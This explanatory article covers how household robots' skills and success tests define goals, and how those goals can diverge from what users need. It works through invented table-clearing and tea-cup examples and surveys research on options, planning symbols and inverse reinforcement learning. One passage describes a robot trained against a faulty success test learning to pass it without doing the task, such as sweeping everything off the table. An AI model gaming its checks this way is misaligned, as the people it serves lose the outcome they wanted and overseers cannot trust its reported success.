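# How a robot's skills define its goals, and how those goals can be tied to what users need

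## Skills, goals and needs: the basic terms

A household robot does chores by running pieces of behaviour that engineers have programmed or trained in advance, such as grasping a cup, opening a drawer or wiping a surface. Each piece has a stopping condition, which determines when it is finished and what counts as success for the robot. The person who asks for the chore has an outcome in mind but usually describes only part of it. Researchers in robot learning, planning and human-robot interaction study how the robot's stopping condition can differ from the outcome the person had in mind.

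*The Task Specification Problem* (Agrawal, 2022) argues that the main obstacle to a robot butler is how people transfer their knowledge to robots, more than hardware or learning algorithms. *China’s first general-purpose humanoid robot undergoes real-home trials* (Shen and Du, 2026) reports that the Chinese company GigaAI has since placed a first batch of 100 humanoids in homes for testing. In a model apartment in Wuhan, one of its robots heated food, cleared the table and loaded a dishwasher. A robot that clears tables needs a definition of a cleared table, which someone has to supply.

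### Skills, goals and success tests

A skill is a reusable unit of robot behaviour, with conditions for starting it and for counting it as done. In *A Taxonomy of Construction Task Activities for Robot Workers*, Sakib, Peng and colleagues (2026) distinguish a skill, which is a capability the robot has learned or been programmed with, from a task, which someone outside the robot sets. Their example is fastening an object with a power tool, which involves positioning the screw or other hardware, positioning the tool, pressing the trigger and pushing. Small skills combine into larger ones in the same way.

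A skill's precondition is what must be true before it can run, and its postcondition is what should be true afterwards. For example, before a robot can grasp a cup, the cup must be in view and within reach, and afterwards it should be in the gripper, the robot's hand. A robot's skill library is the set of skills it can use. In *FEIJOA* (2026), a system for robots that drive around and handle objects, the library contains skills for navigating, picking, placing, pushing and wiping. Each robot body has its own version of the library, because a short arm and a long arm satisfy different preconditions.

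A goal is the set of end states that count as success. It is a set because many arrangements can satisfy one request. For example, a plate can stand anywhere in the sink. A success test is any way of deciding whether the robot has reached the goal. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) surveys about 150 methods of scoring robot behaviour and sorts them by whether the judgement comes from a person, a rule written beforehand, a trained neural network, or signals that the robot's own model already computes, such as its uncertainty. It finds that human judgement lies closest to the intended task but takes time and effort, and that as tests take less time and effort, a high score becomes weaker evidence that the robot did the job.

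A test can also fail to match the instruction it is supposed to check. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Success, Silent Failure*, audited the tests in three simulated benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks for comparing robots. In one task, the robot must place an object on a stand. The test checks that the object is within 3 cm of the stand horizontally and that the gripper has received the command to open, but it doesn't check the object's height. In the simulator, the test passed while a computer mouse was still in the gripper, 21 cm above the stand.

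Song and colleagues use "phantom success" for a run that passes the test without fulfilling the instruction, and "silent failure" for a run that fulfils the instruction but fails the test. In one silent failure, a robot picked up two bottles as instructed, but the test also required both to be at the centre of the table. Across 142 tasks they confirmed 61 defects, 40 of them phantom successes and 21 silent failures. When they re-scored the runs of existing robot models with repaired tests, up to 9.1% of a model's verdicts changed, though the ranking of the models stayed the same. The rules in these benchmarks use exact object positions from the simulator. A robot in a kitchen has to estimate those positions from its cameras, which adds another source of error to its tests.

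### Instruction, intent and need

An instruction is what the user tells the robot to do. The intent behind it is the outcome the user has in mind, including anything they leave unsaid. A need is something a person requires, such as taking medicine on time, whether or not they ask for it.

Instruction, intent and need can easily differ in ordinary requests. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a humanoid robot in a kitchen that was new to it. One request was "I forgot my medicine, can you get it for me?" The medicine was out of view, so the system had to find it from images it had stored earlier. Fetching a package of medicine carries out the instruction, but the speaker presumably intends to get the right package. The need is to take the right dose at the right hour, which a correct delivery helps with but does not guarantee. Another request was to throw away the milk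 and juice cartons that had gone bad, where even carrying out the instruction requires judging which cartons those are.

A mismatch occurs when the end states a robot accepts as success differ from those the user would accept. The robot may accept an outcome the user would reject, or treat one the user would be happy with as a failure.

### A constructed example: clearing the table

In an invented example, a man asks his household robot to "clear the table", which holds a plate, a glass, a half-finished crossword and a pillbox. The robot's table-clearing skill counts as done when the camera detects nothing on the table. The man needs room to eat and his pills within reach at eight o'clock.

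The robot takes the plate and the glass to the dishwasher, drops the crossword into the paper recycling and puts the pillbox in a cupboard. The camera detects a bare surface, so the skill ends as a success. At eight the man has plenty of room, but he doesn't have his pills. He would have been content if the robot had removed the dishes and pushed the crossword and pillbox to one side, but the robot's test would have failed because the surface wasn't bare.

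The robot has not malfunctioned. Someone who read the instruction and saw the bare table might well agree that the robot had done as told. An audit like that of Song and colleagues, which compares tests with instructions, would therefore probably pass this test. The problem arose earlier, when what the man said differed from what he needed. Six steps lead from his need to the bare table, and an error can occur at any of them.

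| Step | In the example | How an error can enter |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Room to eat, and pills within reach at eight | The man has forgotten that his doctor moved the dose to eight |
| Intent | Dishes gone, crossword and pillbox to one side | He pictures an uncluttered table and does not think of the pills |
| Instruction | "Clear the table" | Three words leave out both exceptions |
| Skill choice | The robot runs its table-clearing skill | The library has a skill for emptying a surface and none for making room on it |
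| Success test | The camera detects nothing on the table | The test treats a pillbox like a dirty plate |
| Resulting state | Bare table, pillbox in a cupboard | The glass has rolled off and broken, out of the camera's view |

Most measurements concern the last two steps, where a researcher can compare the robot's assessment with what happened. The simulation study *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026) gives every run two labels: a success flag computed only from the robot's readings of its own body, and the true outcome, taken from the simulator's record of where the object ended up. The flag stands in for the simple check a real robot might use. A run that is flagged as a success but actually failed is called a false success.

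Camera images make some outcomes easier to judge than others. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested how well vision-language models, neural networks that take in images and text together, could judge whether a robot had succeeded. The models were nearly always right when success was visible in an object's movement. When success depended on contact between parts, they did little better than guessing. On assembly tasks, no model exceeded 0.60 balanced accuracy, where guessing scores 0.50. When the evidence was ambiguous, the models tended to declare success. *Towards Agentic Robots* (Qin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar errors in real assembly work. A robot supervised by an AI agent built toy planes, tractors and cars, and failed in eight of 300 trials. In three of those failures, a screw was only partly in, but both the robot's control model and the supervising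 agent judged the step complete.

A camera can easily recognise a bare table, so the test in the example would work well by this standard. A better camera would only make the robot remove the pills more reliably.

### Designer, user and buyer

The designer programs or trains the robot's skills and chooses the success tests. The designer is often a company's engineering team, together with whoever collects the training data. The user is the person the robot serves, and normally gives it instructions. The buyer pays for the robot or for its work.

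Suppose the man's daughter bought the robot. She may care most that her father takes his pills, and might like a message whenever he does not. He may want to finish his crossword and not have the robot report on him. The engineers want a test that works in every customer's kitchen, and "nothing on the table" is easy to program and check. A robot can satisfy any one of these parties and fail the others. The term mismatch refers only to the user, here the father, so a robot that pleases his daughter may still be mismatched with him.

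Designers make some of these choices for users, long before anyone uses the robot. In a project on teaching robots to set a table, which MIT News described in 2020, the designer picked one of four criteria before training began. Each criterion struck a different balance between flexibility and the risk of failure, and the advice was to be stricter where a failure would be dangerous.

Business arrangements can widen the distance further. Frandino (2026) reports in *Can a humanoid robot clean your house?* that a San Francisco company offers humanoid robots as a home cleaning service. Customers pay for cleaning rather than for a robot, so a firm stands between the resident and the machine. Zhi-Xuan argues in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that everyone with a stake in an AI system should negotiate and agree on the standards it follows. In the case of the man's robot, he, his daughter and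 the manufacturer would have to agree on whether it may move a pillbox at all. A manufacturer probably couldn't negotiate with every household, so much depends on the robot's default settings and what its owners can change.

### Two ways of building a robot

Robot builders now connect instructions to movements in two main ways. In a modular system, a planner reads the instruction and calls separate skills. A vision-language-action model is a single trained network that turns camera images and words directly into movements.

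TiPToP, the modular system of Shen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *TiPToP*, works as follows. A camera on the robot's wrist records the scene once. A vision-language model lists the objects and translates the instruction into a logical statement. For "serve peanut butter crackers on each tray", the statement is

On(crackers_right, tray_right) ∧ On(crackers_left, tray_left),

where ∧ means "and". The planner then searches for a sequence of picks and placements that makes both parts true, including, in this case, moving a soft-drink can out of the way. The arm carries out the plan without looking again. In this design the goal sits in the logical statement, which a person could read before the robot moves. An instruction to clear the table would have to become a list of objects and destinations, and the man could check whether the pillbox was on it.

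A vision-language-action model has no such list. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes three parts: an encoder that extracts features from the images, a language-model core that combines them with the words, and a decoder that outputs motor commands. Shen and colleagues compared TiPToP with π0.5-DROID, a model of this type that its makers had fine-tuned on 350 hours of demonstrations. The goal of such a network is stored in its weights, which training has shaped toward the outcomes of the demonstrations. The instruction only guides the network toward one of those outcomes.

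TiPToP succeeded in 98 of 165 trials and π0.5-DROID in 55. The gap was smaller in the 15 scenes that an outside team ran, where TiPToP succeeded 42 times out of 75 and π0.5-DROID 27 times. On simple jobs the trained network did slightly better, with 27 successes out of 40 to TiPToP's 22, partly because it could try again after a slipped grasp. TiPToP's lead came from cluttered scenes, jobs with several steps, and instructions that needed interpreting, such as "pick up the largest toy". These results do not settle which design is better, since newer trained networks came much closer to TiPToP on a separate benchmark. The more lasting difference is that builders can trace a modular system's failures to particular components, but cannot get a comparable breakdown from a single network. In 173 further trials, Shen and colleagues traced all 55 of TiPToP's failures this way: 31 to grasping, 13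 to errors in the estimated shapes of objects, six to the vision-language model and five to the planner.

Many current systems mix the designs. Qin and colleagues describe some in which a general AI model issues intermediate instructions and a vision-language-action model carries them out, so part of the goal is in readable words and part is in the weights. In HomeBody, a general model calls the skill library directly, without a trained action network. General models can also control a robot arm without any skill library. Qin and colleagues report that GPT-6 Astra, with no training on the tasks, succeeded in 22.48% of runs across 42 simulated tasks in the RoboDojo benchmark, compared with 6.91% for π0.5. Song and colleagues found that RoboDojo's tests are more often too strict than too lenient, so both figures may be somewhat low.

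### State, policy and reward

A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings at one moment, including the position of every object and joint and whether the cupboard door is shut. The robot receives only an observation, which is the part of the state that its sensors pick up. In the table example, the final state includes a pillbox behind a cupboard door, but the camera image of the table doesn't show it.

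A policy is the rule that selects the robot's next action. Shen and colleagues write it as

a_t = π(o_t, q_t | L).

Here a_t is the action at time t, π is the policy, o_t is the camera images, q_t is the joint positions and L is the instruction. The formula covers both a trained network, which evaluates π many times a second, and TiPToP, which computes a complete movement from the first observation.

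A reward is a number that measures how good a state or an action was. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, adjusting it to increase the total reward. Designers can use a success test as the reward, giving 1 to a run that passes and 0 to one that fails. Wan and colleagues describe SimpleVLA-RL, a system that trained a vision-language-action model with the simulator's success check as its only reward. Starting from one demonstration per task, the model reached near-perfect scores on that check.

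Any fault in the test then becomes part of what the robot learns. If the robot gets a reward of 1 for a bare table, it earns as much by sweeping everything onto the floor as by carrying the dishes to the kitchen, and sweeping is quicker. Wan and colleagues warn that a policy trained against a faulty test will learn to pass it without doing the task. However, the demonstration they cite used language models on reasoning problems, and they knew of none with robots when they wrote in 2026.

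## How one skill defines a goal

Three definitions of a skill are in common use, and they differ in where they put the goal. The option comes from reinforcement learning, the operator with preconditions and postconditions comes from planning, and the goal-conditioned skill comes from work on robots that learn many tasks with one policy. The man's table-clearing skill fits all three definitions, but an engineer would have to change a different part of the skill under each one to save his pillbox.

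### Options

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced the option so that a learning system could choose among whole courses of action, such as opening a door, as well as single movements. An option has three parts:

⟨I, π, β⟩

The initiation set I contains the states in which the option can start. The policy π selects actions while the option runs. The termination condition β gives the probability that the option stops in each state. In an option for opening a door, I contains the states in which a door is present, π makes the robot reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and β stops the option when the door is open.

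The goal can't always be read from β, though it can in the door example. The same paper also describes a mobile robot that docks with its battery charger. The option can run only while the charger is in sight, and β equals 1 both when the robot has docked and when it has lost sight of the charger. The option stops in either case, but only docking is a success. Options can also time out without reaching any particular state. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) describes options whose stopping probability is zero everywhere, so they end only when the training episode ends.

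Sutton and colleagues therefore add the goal separately, by assigning a subgoal value g(s) to each state in which the option may stop. In their experiment, a simulated agent moved around a set of rooms connected by hallways. An option for reaching one hallway earned +1 for stopping there and 0 for stopping in the room's other hallway. The agent moved at random, and the values it learned from this experience alone approached the correct ones. But the experimenters chose the subgoal values themselves. The paper takes subgoals as given and lists their source among the issues that "remain incompletely understood".

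For the table, β might stop the skill when the surface is bare, when the arm jams or after ten minutes. An engineer might give the bare surface a value of 1 and the other two outcomes 0. To save the pillbox, the engineer would have to give a high value to the states with the pillbox still on the table, and also change β so that the skill stops there instead of continuing until the table is bare.

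### Preconditions and postconditions

Planning systems describe a skill by its preconditions and postconditions. *A Review of Robot Learning for Manipulation* (2019) defines a postcondition as a model of the skill's outcome, which describes the states the robot will be in after the skill has run. A navigation skill might have the postcondition AtTableB. A postcondition in this sense is a prediction, and it can include effects nobody wants, as when a mopping skill leaves the floor clean but also wet. A planner chains skills by comparing these predictions with a goal that comes from outside the skills.

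Robot software uses postconditions in different ways. *SkiROS2* (2023), a control platform, uses them as the test of success, so a skill fails if its postconditions do not hold after its program finishes. *PROSKILL* (2024), a formal language for programming skills, also has postconditions for failures. Its takeoff skill for a flying robot has three expected flight states: in the air, on the ground, and in the air but unsafe. "On the ground" correctly describes a failed takeoff, but it is not the goal of taking off. To find the goal in such a program, a reader has to check which outcome the programmer labelled a success.

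A recent version of the definition has six parts. In *Autonomous Integration and Improvement of Robotic Assembly using Skill Graph Representations* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a skill is

S = (v, N, π, P_pre, P_post, E),

where v is a verb such as "pick", N is the set of objects, robots and surroundings it applies to, π is the policy, P_pre and P_post are the preconditions and postconditions, and E is an evaluator. The evaluator sounds like the part that judges success, but its job is to compare ways of doing the same thing. For an object wider than the gripper, it favours a robot with a suction cup. During planning, it assigns each skill a cost based on execution time in simulation, and the builders later update it from records of real runs so that it estimates how likely the skill is to succeed. What counts as succeeding is still up to the postcondition. A table-clearing skill with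 an excellent evaluator would find the fastest and most reliable way to a bare table, and the pillbox would go into the cupboard sooner.

Yu and colleagues used this system to build LEGO structures with two robot arms. One failure they mention is that a structure collapses after small errors accumulate over several steps. Presumably, each brick can be close enough to its target to satisfy its own step's postcondition while the structure as a whole becomes unstable.

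### Goals with an achievement function

Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, define a goal as a pair

g = (z_g, R_g).

The goal embedding z_g is a compact code for the goal, such as a set of coordinates, an encoded image or an encoded sentence. The goal-achievement function R_g measures progress toward the goal. A skill is a goal together with a policy for reaching it. One policy network can have many skills because it takes z_g as an input and behaves differently when z_g changes.

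A common achievement function gives a reward only when the robot gets close enough:

R_g(s) = 1 if D(φ(s), z_g) < ε, and 0 otherwise.

Here φ picks out some features of the state s, D measures the distance between those features and the target z_g, and ε is the tolerance. Suppose φ gives the position of the plate, z_g is the centre of the sink and ε is 20 cm. Then every state with the plate within 20 cm of that point is a success, wherever the glass is. Whoever chose φ has decided, perhaps without thinking about it, that the glass doesn't matter.

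Other goals are yes-or-no questions in ordinary language, such as "Is the cylinder in the drawer?", and some systems learn R_g for these from labelled examples. In either case, Colas and colleagues hold that the achievement function defines what it means to achieve the goal. So two robots that receive the same encoded words, "clear the table", can have different goals if only one robot's achievement function ignores pillboxes. In the standard setting, engineers fix both the set of goals and the reward functions in advance.

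### Counting the arrangements

Since a goal is a set of end states, it is possible to count how many the table-clearing test accepts. To keep the numbers small, let each of the four objects (plate, glass, crossword and pillbox) end up on the table, in the sink, in the bin or on a shelf. That makes 4^4 = 256 possible arrangements. The test "nothing on the table" leaves three places for each object, so it accepts

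3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 3^4 = 81

of them. The man wants the pillbox left on the table. In all 81 arrangements it is somewhere else, so none of the 81 is what he wants.

The test also rejects arrangements that he would be happy with. Suppose he wants the plate and the glass in the sink and the pillbox on the table, and doesn't mind whether the crossword stays on the table or goes on a shelf. Then two of the 256 arrangements suit him. An engineer who learned of his complaint might try several repairs:

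| Test | Accepted | Accepted but unwanted | Wanted but rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing on the table | 81 | 81 | 2 |
| Nothing on the table except the pillbox | 27 | 26 | 1 |
| Plate and glass off the table | 144 | 142 | 0 |
| Plate and glass in the sink, pillbox on the table | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Plate and glass in the sink, crossword and pillbox on the table | 1 | 0 | 1 |

With the obvious repair, an exception for the pillbox, the test still accepts the glass in the bin and rejects a table with the crossword on it. A test that requires only that the dishes leave the table no longer rejects arrangements the man wants, but it accepts 142 that he doesn't. The fourth test makes only two errors, on the crossword in the sink and the crossword in the bin. To fix these, the engineer would have to know how the man feels about his crossword.

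These counts do not show how often a robot would go wrong. A robot with a fixed program for carrying dishes to the sink would never put the plate in the bin, even if its test allowed that. The counts matter more when a robot learns with the test as its reward, since it might then learn to produce any of the accepted arrangements. The counts also treat the table as a single place, but a test of whether the man has room to eat would have to distinguish the middle of the table from its edge.

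The same runs of an experiment can produce quite different results depending on the test for success. Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable robotic manipulation through compositional skill reuse*, had a robot arm sort ten objects into containers by feel, in 30 trials. It put 279 of the 300 objects (93.0%) in the right container, but got all ten right in only 16 trials (53.3%). Independent errors would give roughly the same result, since 0.93^10 is about 0.48. The share of objects sorted correctly is probably the relevant figure for someone sorting laundry, while someone sorting a week's pills would need the share of trials with no errors.

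### What an end state leaves out

All the tests in the table above check only where the objects are once the robot has finished. The robot could scratch the floor on the way to the sink without changing the result, and a test can rule out a side effect like this only if someone has thought of it. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Abbeel and colleagues attribute such side effects to robots following rewards in situations the designers did not have in mind.

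The end state also doesn't show how the robot did the job. It may have snatched the plate while the man was still eating. The end state may not show the order of events either, such as whether the man got his pills before or after his meal. A reward that depends only on the current state cannot express "do this before that", which is the example in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019).

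One remedy is to judge the whole run. *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues, 2017) uses demonstrations to infer specifications, each of which is either true or false of a complete run. Such specifications can be combined with "and" and "or" more neatly than numerical rewards can. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) also points out that a small change in the workspace can change the task that a fixed reward encodes. Suppose a robot gets 5 points for putting the plate in the sink and 3 for putting it on the shelf, and loses 1 for every metre it travels. With both places 1 m away, it scores 4 for the sink and 2 for the shelf. If the sink is moved to 4 m away, it scores only 1 for the sink, so it will start putting dirty plates on the shelf. The specification "the plate ends up in the sink" still means the same thing after the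 move.

Existing robot software checks more than the end state. *SkiROS2* has hold-conditions, which must be true throughout a skill and which the software checks at every step of the control loop. "Keep the glass upright" could be one. *PROSKILL* lets a programmer specify how long an action takes. A designer can also put the missing information into the state itself. *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* (2020) includes the time step in the state, so that a reward can depend on where the agent is at the final moment. In principle, the state could include a complete record of what the robot did, and an end-state test could then cover anything, but somebody would still have to decide which parts of the record count as a failure.

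Some goals have no natural end state. Ren and colleagues' robot arm has a skill called Track, which keeps the gripper aligned with a moving object. The skill succeeds for as long as the alignment lasts and leaves no result afterwards. Keeping someone company is similar but much harder to test. If the man's daughter asks the robot to keep him company until she arrives, the robot can stop when she arrives, but her arrival doesn't show whether he had any company. A robot that stood silently in the corner would stop at the same moment as one that had played cards with him. A hold-condition such as "stay within two metres" is easy to check, but the silent robot would meet it too. For continuing goals, designers of robots that learn on their own sometimes use a drive, which is a number that measures how far a purpose is from being satisfied, but a drive also needs something measurable to track.

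Other skills change only what the robot knows. Yu and colleagues count "Detect" as a skill because it updates their system's belief about the world, even though finding the pillbox leaves the table unchanged.

### Does every skill have a goal?

Some definitions of a skill require it to have a goal. Sakib and colleagues, for example, include the words "to achieve a goal" in theirs. *A novel Skill-based Programming Paradigm based on Autonomous Playing and Skill-centric Testing* (Hangl, Mennel and Piater, 2017) instead starts with behaviours, which have no goal. A behaviour is anything a robot can do, written b: S → S because it turns one state into another. A skill is a behaviour plus a success predicate, a function that returns true or false for the resulting state. A teacher can supply the predicate, or the robot can learn it from sensor readings of successful runs.

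Defining a skill as a behaviour paired with a predicate is useful because one behaviour can belong to several skills. An arm movement that carries a pillbox from the table to a cupboard is tidying if the predicate is "the table is bare", and keeping medicine away from a visiting child if the predicate is "the pillbox is behind a closed door". The two skills also have different domains of applicability, which Hangl and colleagues define as the set of starting states from which the behaviour makes the predicate true. If there is also a newspaper on the table, the movement still keeps the medicine away from the child but fails to tidy the table.

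Robots can also learn skills that aim at no particular outcome. In *VendiRL* (Lintunen, 2025), a simulated agent practises a fixed number of skills and is rewarded for how much they differ, measured as the effective number of distinct skills. In one illustration with eight skills, this number was 2.646 for random movements and 7.617 after training with an existing method. The "goal" is an index that selects which skill to practise. Each skill leads to some end state, but none counts as success or failure. Lintunen still uses the term "goal" because any behaviour that tries to maximise some reward can be written as a goal paired with a skill.

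If that is enough for having a goal, everything has one. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) warns that every policy trivially maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to doing exactly what the policy does. The paper's measure avoids this problem by considering only utility functions over a chosen set of variables that excludes the agent's actions. Relabelling, a training technique that *Rewriting History with Inverse RL* analyses, deliberately chooses a goal to fit the behaviour. It takes a failed run and treats the state the robot reached as the goal. If the robot dropped a glass, the run becomes an example of how to get a glass onto the floor. This is a good way to learn from failures, but it doesn't mean that the robot was trying to drop the glass.

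*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and argues that goal-directedness can't be measured objectively, because such a measure only shows how well a formal model fits the system. In one of its examples, a quick win in tennis fits both the goal of winning the match and the goal of winning it in under a certain number of minutes. The argument is convincing for systems known only from their behaviour, but weaker for a skill with a written success test, because an observer can look up what counts as success. So every skill has a goal if any goal that fits will do, but saying so tells us nothing about the skill, and not every skill has a definite set of successful end states.

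### One behaviour, many rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward function that would make an expert's observed behaviour the best thing to do. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that for any observed policy, a large set of reward functions makes it optimal, a problem they called degeneracy. In the simplest case, the reward is the same everywhere, so every policy earns the same and the observed one is as good as any. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that multiplying a reward by a positive number also does not change which policies are optimal.

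A less obvious case involves a potential, which is any function Φ that assigns a number to each state. From a reward R one can build another,

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where s is the current state, a the action, s′ the next state and γ a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. When the rewards of a long run are added up, the Φ of each state along the way appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and these cancel. Only −Φ of the starting state remains. The robot can't change where it started, so R and R′ rank all policies in the same order. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the matching theorem. For an expert who usually but not always takes the better action, in a known environment with a known γ, behaviour determines the reward up to such a potential and no further.

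Even more rewards fit an expert who always takes the best action. An observer who sees the robot put the pillbox in the cupboard can't tell whether the reward is for bare tables, for medicine out of a child's reach or for everything being in its usual place. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) still calls the problem "inherently ill-posed". The usual remedies add a rule for choosing one reward, such as picking the reward that assumes the least beyond what the demonstrations show. The robot can then work with that reward, but it may not be the expert's.

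Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, instead estimate the whole set of rewards that fit. They proved that any method needs a number of samples of at least the order of

(H³SA / ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S),

where H is the length of the task in steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the permitted error and δ the permitted probability of failure. By this bound, a task twice as long can require eight times the data. At the end the observer has a more accurate set, which may still contain many rewards.

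Watching the expert in different surroundings helps more. *Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* shows that, for experts who act with some randomness, behaviour under the same reward in two sufficiently different environments determines that reward up to a constant. In the man's kitchen, a vase of flowers that always stands on the table would help distinguish two possible rewards. A robot rewarded for bare tables would remove the vase, and one rewarded for keeping things in their usual places would leave it. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. As *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, someone who only wants an optimal policy can use any reward with the same optimal policies as the true one. In a kitchen where nothing ever changed, it would make no difference which of these rewards the robot had.

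An explicit success test removes part of the ambiguity about a skill's goal. If the table-clearing program contains the condition "no object detected on the table", nobody has to guess from the robot's movements whether the skill is about bare tables or about children. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) points out that different sources of data can carry complementary information about a reward. A written test is another such source. A network trained only on demonstrations may have no written test, in which case the ambiguity remains.

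Even where the test exists, it doesn't fully specify what the designer wanted. It gives all 81 bare-table arrangements the same score, so it doesn't show which of them the designer would have preferred or whether the designer cared how the robot got there. It is also evidence only about the designer, and nothing in the program is about the man's pills.

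## How a skill library limits the goals a robot can be given

A robot can only produce states that some sequence of its skills leads to, whatever a person asks for. The man with the pillbox wants his dishes cleared and his pills left where they are. If the robot's only relevant skill empties the whole table, it can't do this, however well it understands him. The skill library also affects which differences between outcomes the robot's planner takes into account.

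### Checking a plan one skill at a time

*Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2014) shows which facts a robot must represent to plan with a given set of skills. Designers had usually chosen these facts by hand. The paper proves that symbols for the skills' preconditions and effects are "both necessary and sufficient" for this planning. A symbol here names a test that the robot can run on a state, and so also the set of states that pass the test.

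*From Skills to Symbols* (Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, 2018) gives the full version of the result. In one example, a robot must fetch a key and open a lock. Its cameras and joints produce a great deal of data. But if it has skills for approaching the key and the lock, picking up the key and using it, four yes-or-no facts are enough for planning: whether it is near the key, whether it is next to the lock, whether it holds the key and whether the lock is open.

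The proof is a procedure for checking whether a plan can run. Let Z₀ be the set of states the robot might start in, let o₁, o₂, … be the skills in the plan, and let I(o) be the initiation set of skill o, which is the set of states where o can start.

1. Check that every state in Z₀ is also in I(o₁). If even one is not, the first skill might be unable to start.
2. Compute the image of Z₀, which is the set of all states the robot could be in after running o₁ from somewhere in Z₀: Im(Z₀, o₁) = {s′ : P(s′ | s, o₁) > 0 for some s in Z₀}. Call this set Z₁.
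3. Check that every state in Z₁ is also in I(o₂), compute Z₂, and continue to the end of the plan.

The plan is feasible, meaning certain to run to the end, if and only if every check passes. The procedure uses only initiation sets and images, so being able to represent these is sufficient for testing a plan. It is also necessary, because any other correct test must give the same answers. According to the 2014 paper, a shortcut might work in a particular environment, for instance if every skill updated an indicator of which skills could run next. But for any shortcut, one can construct another environment in which it gives a wrong answer.

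Certainty is too strict a standard for real robots. Their skills sometimes fail, and a robot that learns its initiation sets from experience only learns them approximately. In a simulated playroom, Konidaris and colleagues found that a tiny error in one learned boundary could make a workable plan fail the check. Their probabilistic version therefore replaces the starting set with a probability distribution Z₀(s), and the yes-or-no membership of an initiation set with a probability. The chance that a plan of n skills runs to the end is

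∏ⱼ₌₁ⁿ ∫ P(s ∈ I(oⱼ)) Zⱼ₋₁(s) ds,

where Zⱼ₋₁ is the distribution of states after the first j − 1 skills, given that all of them could run. For example, an agent in a simple video game learned that jumping left from a certain block landed it on a ledge with probability 0.53 and on the floor otherwise. If the next skill can start only on the ledge, a plan made of the jump and that skill has a 53% chance of running.

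### How a goal enters the plan

Konidaris and colleagues add a goal to the procedure by treating it as an extra skill at the end of the plan. This skill's initiation set is g, the set of goal states, and the skill does nothing and stops at once. A plan ending in this skill passes the last check only if the robot is guaranteed to be in g by then. The goal is therefore a precondition that someone supplies from outside, and the theorem holds for any g, whether or not it is what the user wants.

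A robot's skills determine which goals have a feasible plan. Some skills always end in the same set of states, wherever they start. If every skill in the library is like this, a feasible goal must include all the possible end states of at least one skill. The 2014 paper illustrates this with a robot in a room. If its skills take it to the middle of each wall, the natural symbols are "at left wall", "at right wall" and so on. If its skills follow the walls, the symbols refer to the corners. With the first library, a user can send the robot to the left wall, but no plan is certain to put it in a corner.

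A small example in *Learning High-Level Planning Symbols from Intrinsically Motivated Experience* (Oddi, Rasconi and colleagues, 2019) shows how much a library can exclude. The paper applies the method to skills that a simulated robot learned without being given a task, so that users can then set goals in the resulting symbols. The example has six bulbs in a row. Touching bulb 1 lights it. Bulbs 2 to 5 light when touched only if the previous bulb is lit. Touching bulb 6 lights it and switches off all the others.

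Six bulbs have 2⁶ = 64 on-off patterns. If all the bulbs are off at the start, the lit bulbs among the first five always form an unbroken run from bulb 1. That run can have any length from zero to five, and bulb 6 can be on or off, so the robot can reach 6 × 2 = 12 patterns. A user could describe "only bulb 3 lit" in the robot's symbols, but no sequence of its skills would achieve it. A skill for unscrewing bulbs would let the robot reach many more patterns.

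A goal can also lose detail when a system translates it into symbols. In *Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning* (Keller, Tanneberg and Peters, 2025), the robot learns both its symbols and its skills from demonstrations, then represents a user's goal by the learned facts that are true in all the goal states. Suppose the man wants his cup on the tray with the handle toward him. If the robot has learned a symbol for "cup on tray" but none for the direction of the handle, the goal becomes "cup on tray". If he would instead accept the cup on either the tray or the table, neither fact is true in all the goal states, so the translation omits both and may allow the cup to be on the floor.

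### Whose cup is it?

Suppose the man's daughter is visiting and has a cold, and each of them has a cup on the kitchen counter. He asks for tea and wants it in his own cup. The robot has three skills. The probabilities below are invented.

| Skill | Precondition | Effect | Success with his cup | Success with hers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp | Cup on counter, gripper empty | Cup in gripper | 0.90 | 0.96 |
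| Fill | Cup in gripper | Full cup in gripper | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Hand over | Full cup in gripper | Man has a full cup | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The goal is "the man has a full cup". His cup and another cup are both on the counter and the gripper is empty, so the robot can start by running Grasp on either one. The effect of Grasp is the precondition of Fill, the effect of Fill is the precondition of Hand over, and the effect of Hand over is the goal. These checks give the same result for both cups, so the planner can't use them to select his.

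The success probabilities make the problem worse, because a planner that chooses the more reliable plan will bring him his daughter's cup instead of his own. The plan with his cup succeeds with probability 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.84, and the plan with hers succeeds with probability 0.96 × 0.95 × 0.98 ≈ 0.89, perhaps because her cup has a bigger handle.

Suppose the two of them had swapped cups that morning. The preconditions, effects and probabilities for each cup would be unchanged, so the planner would choose the same cup, which would now be the right one. The planner's choice therefore can't depend on who owns the cup.

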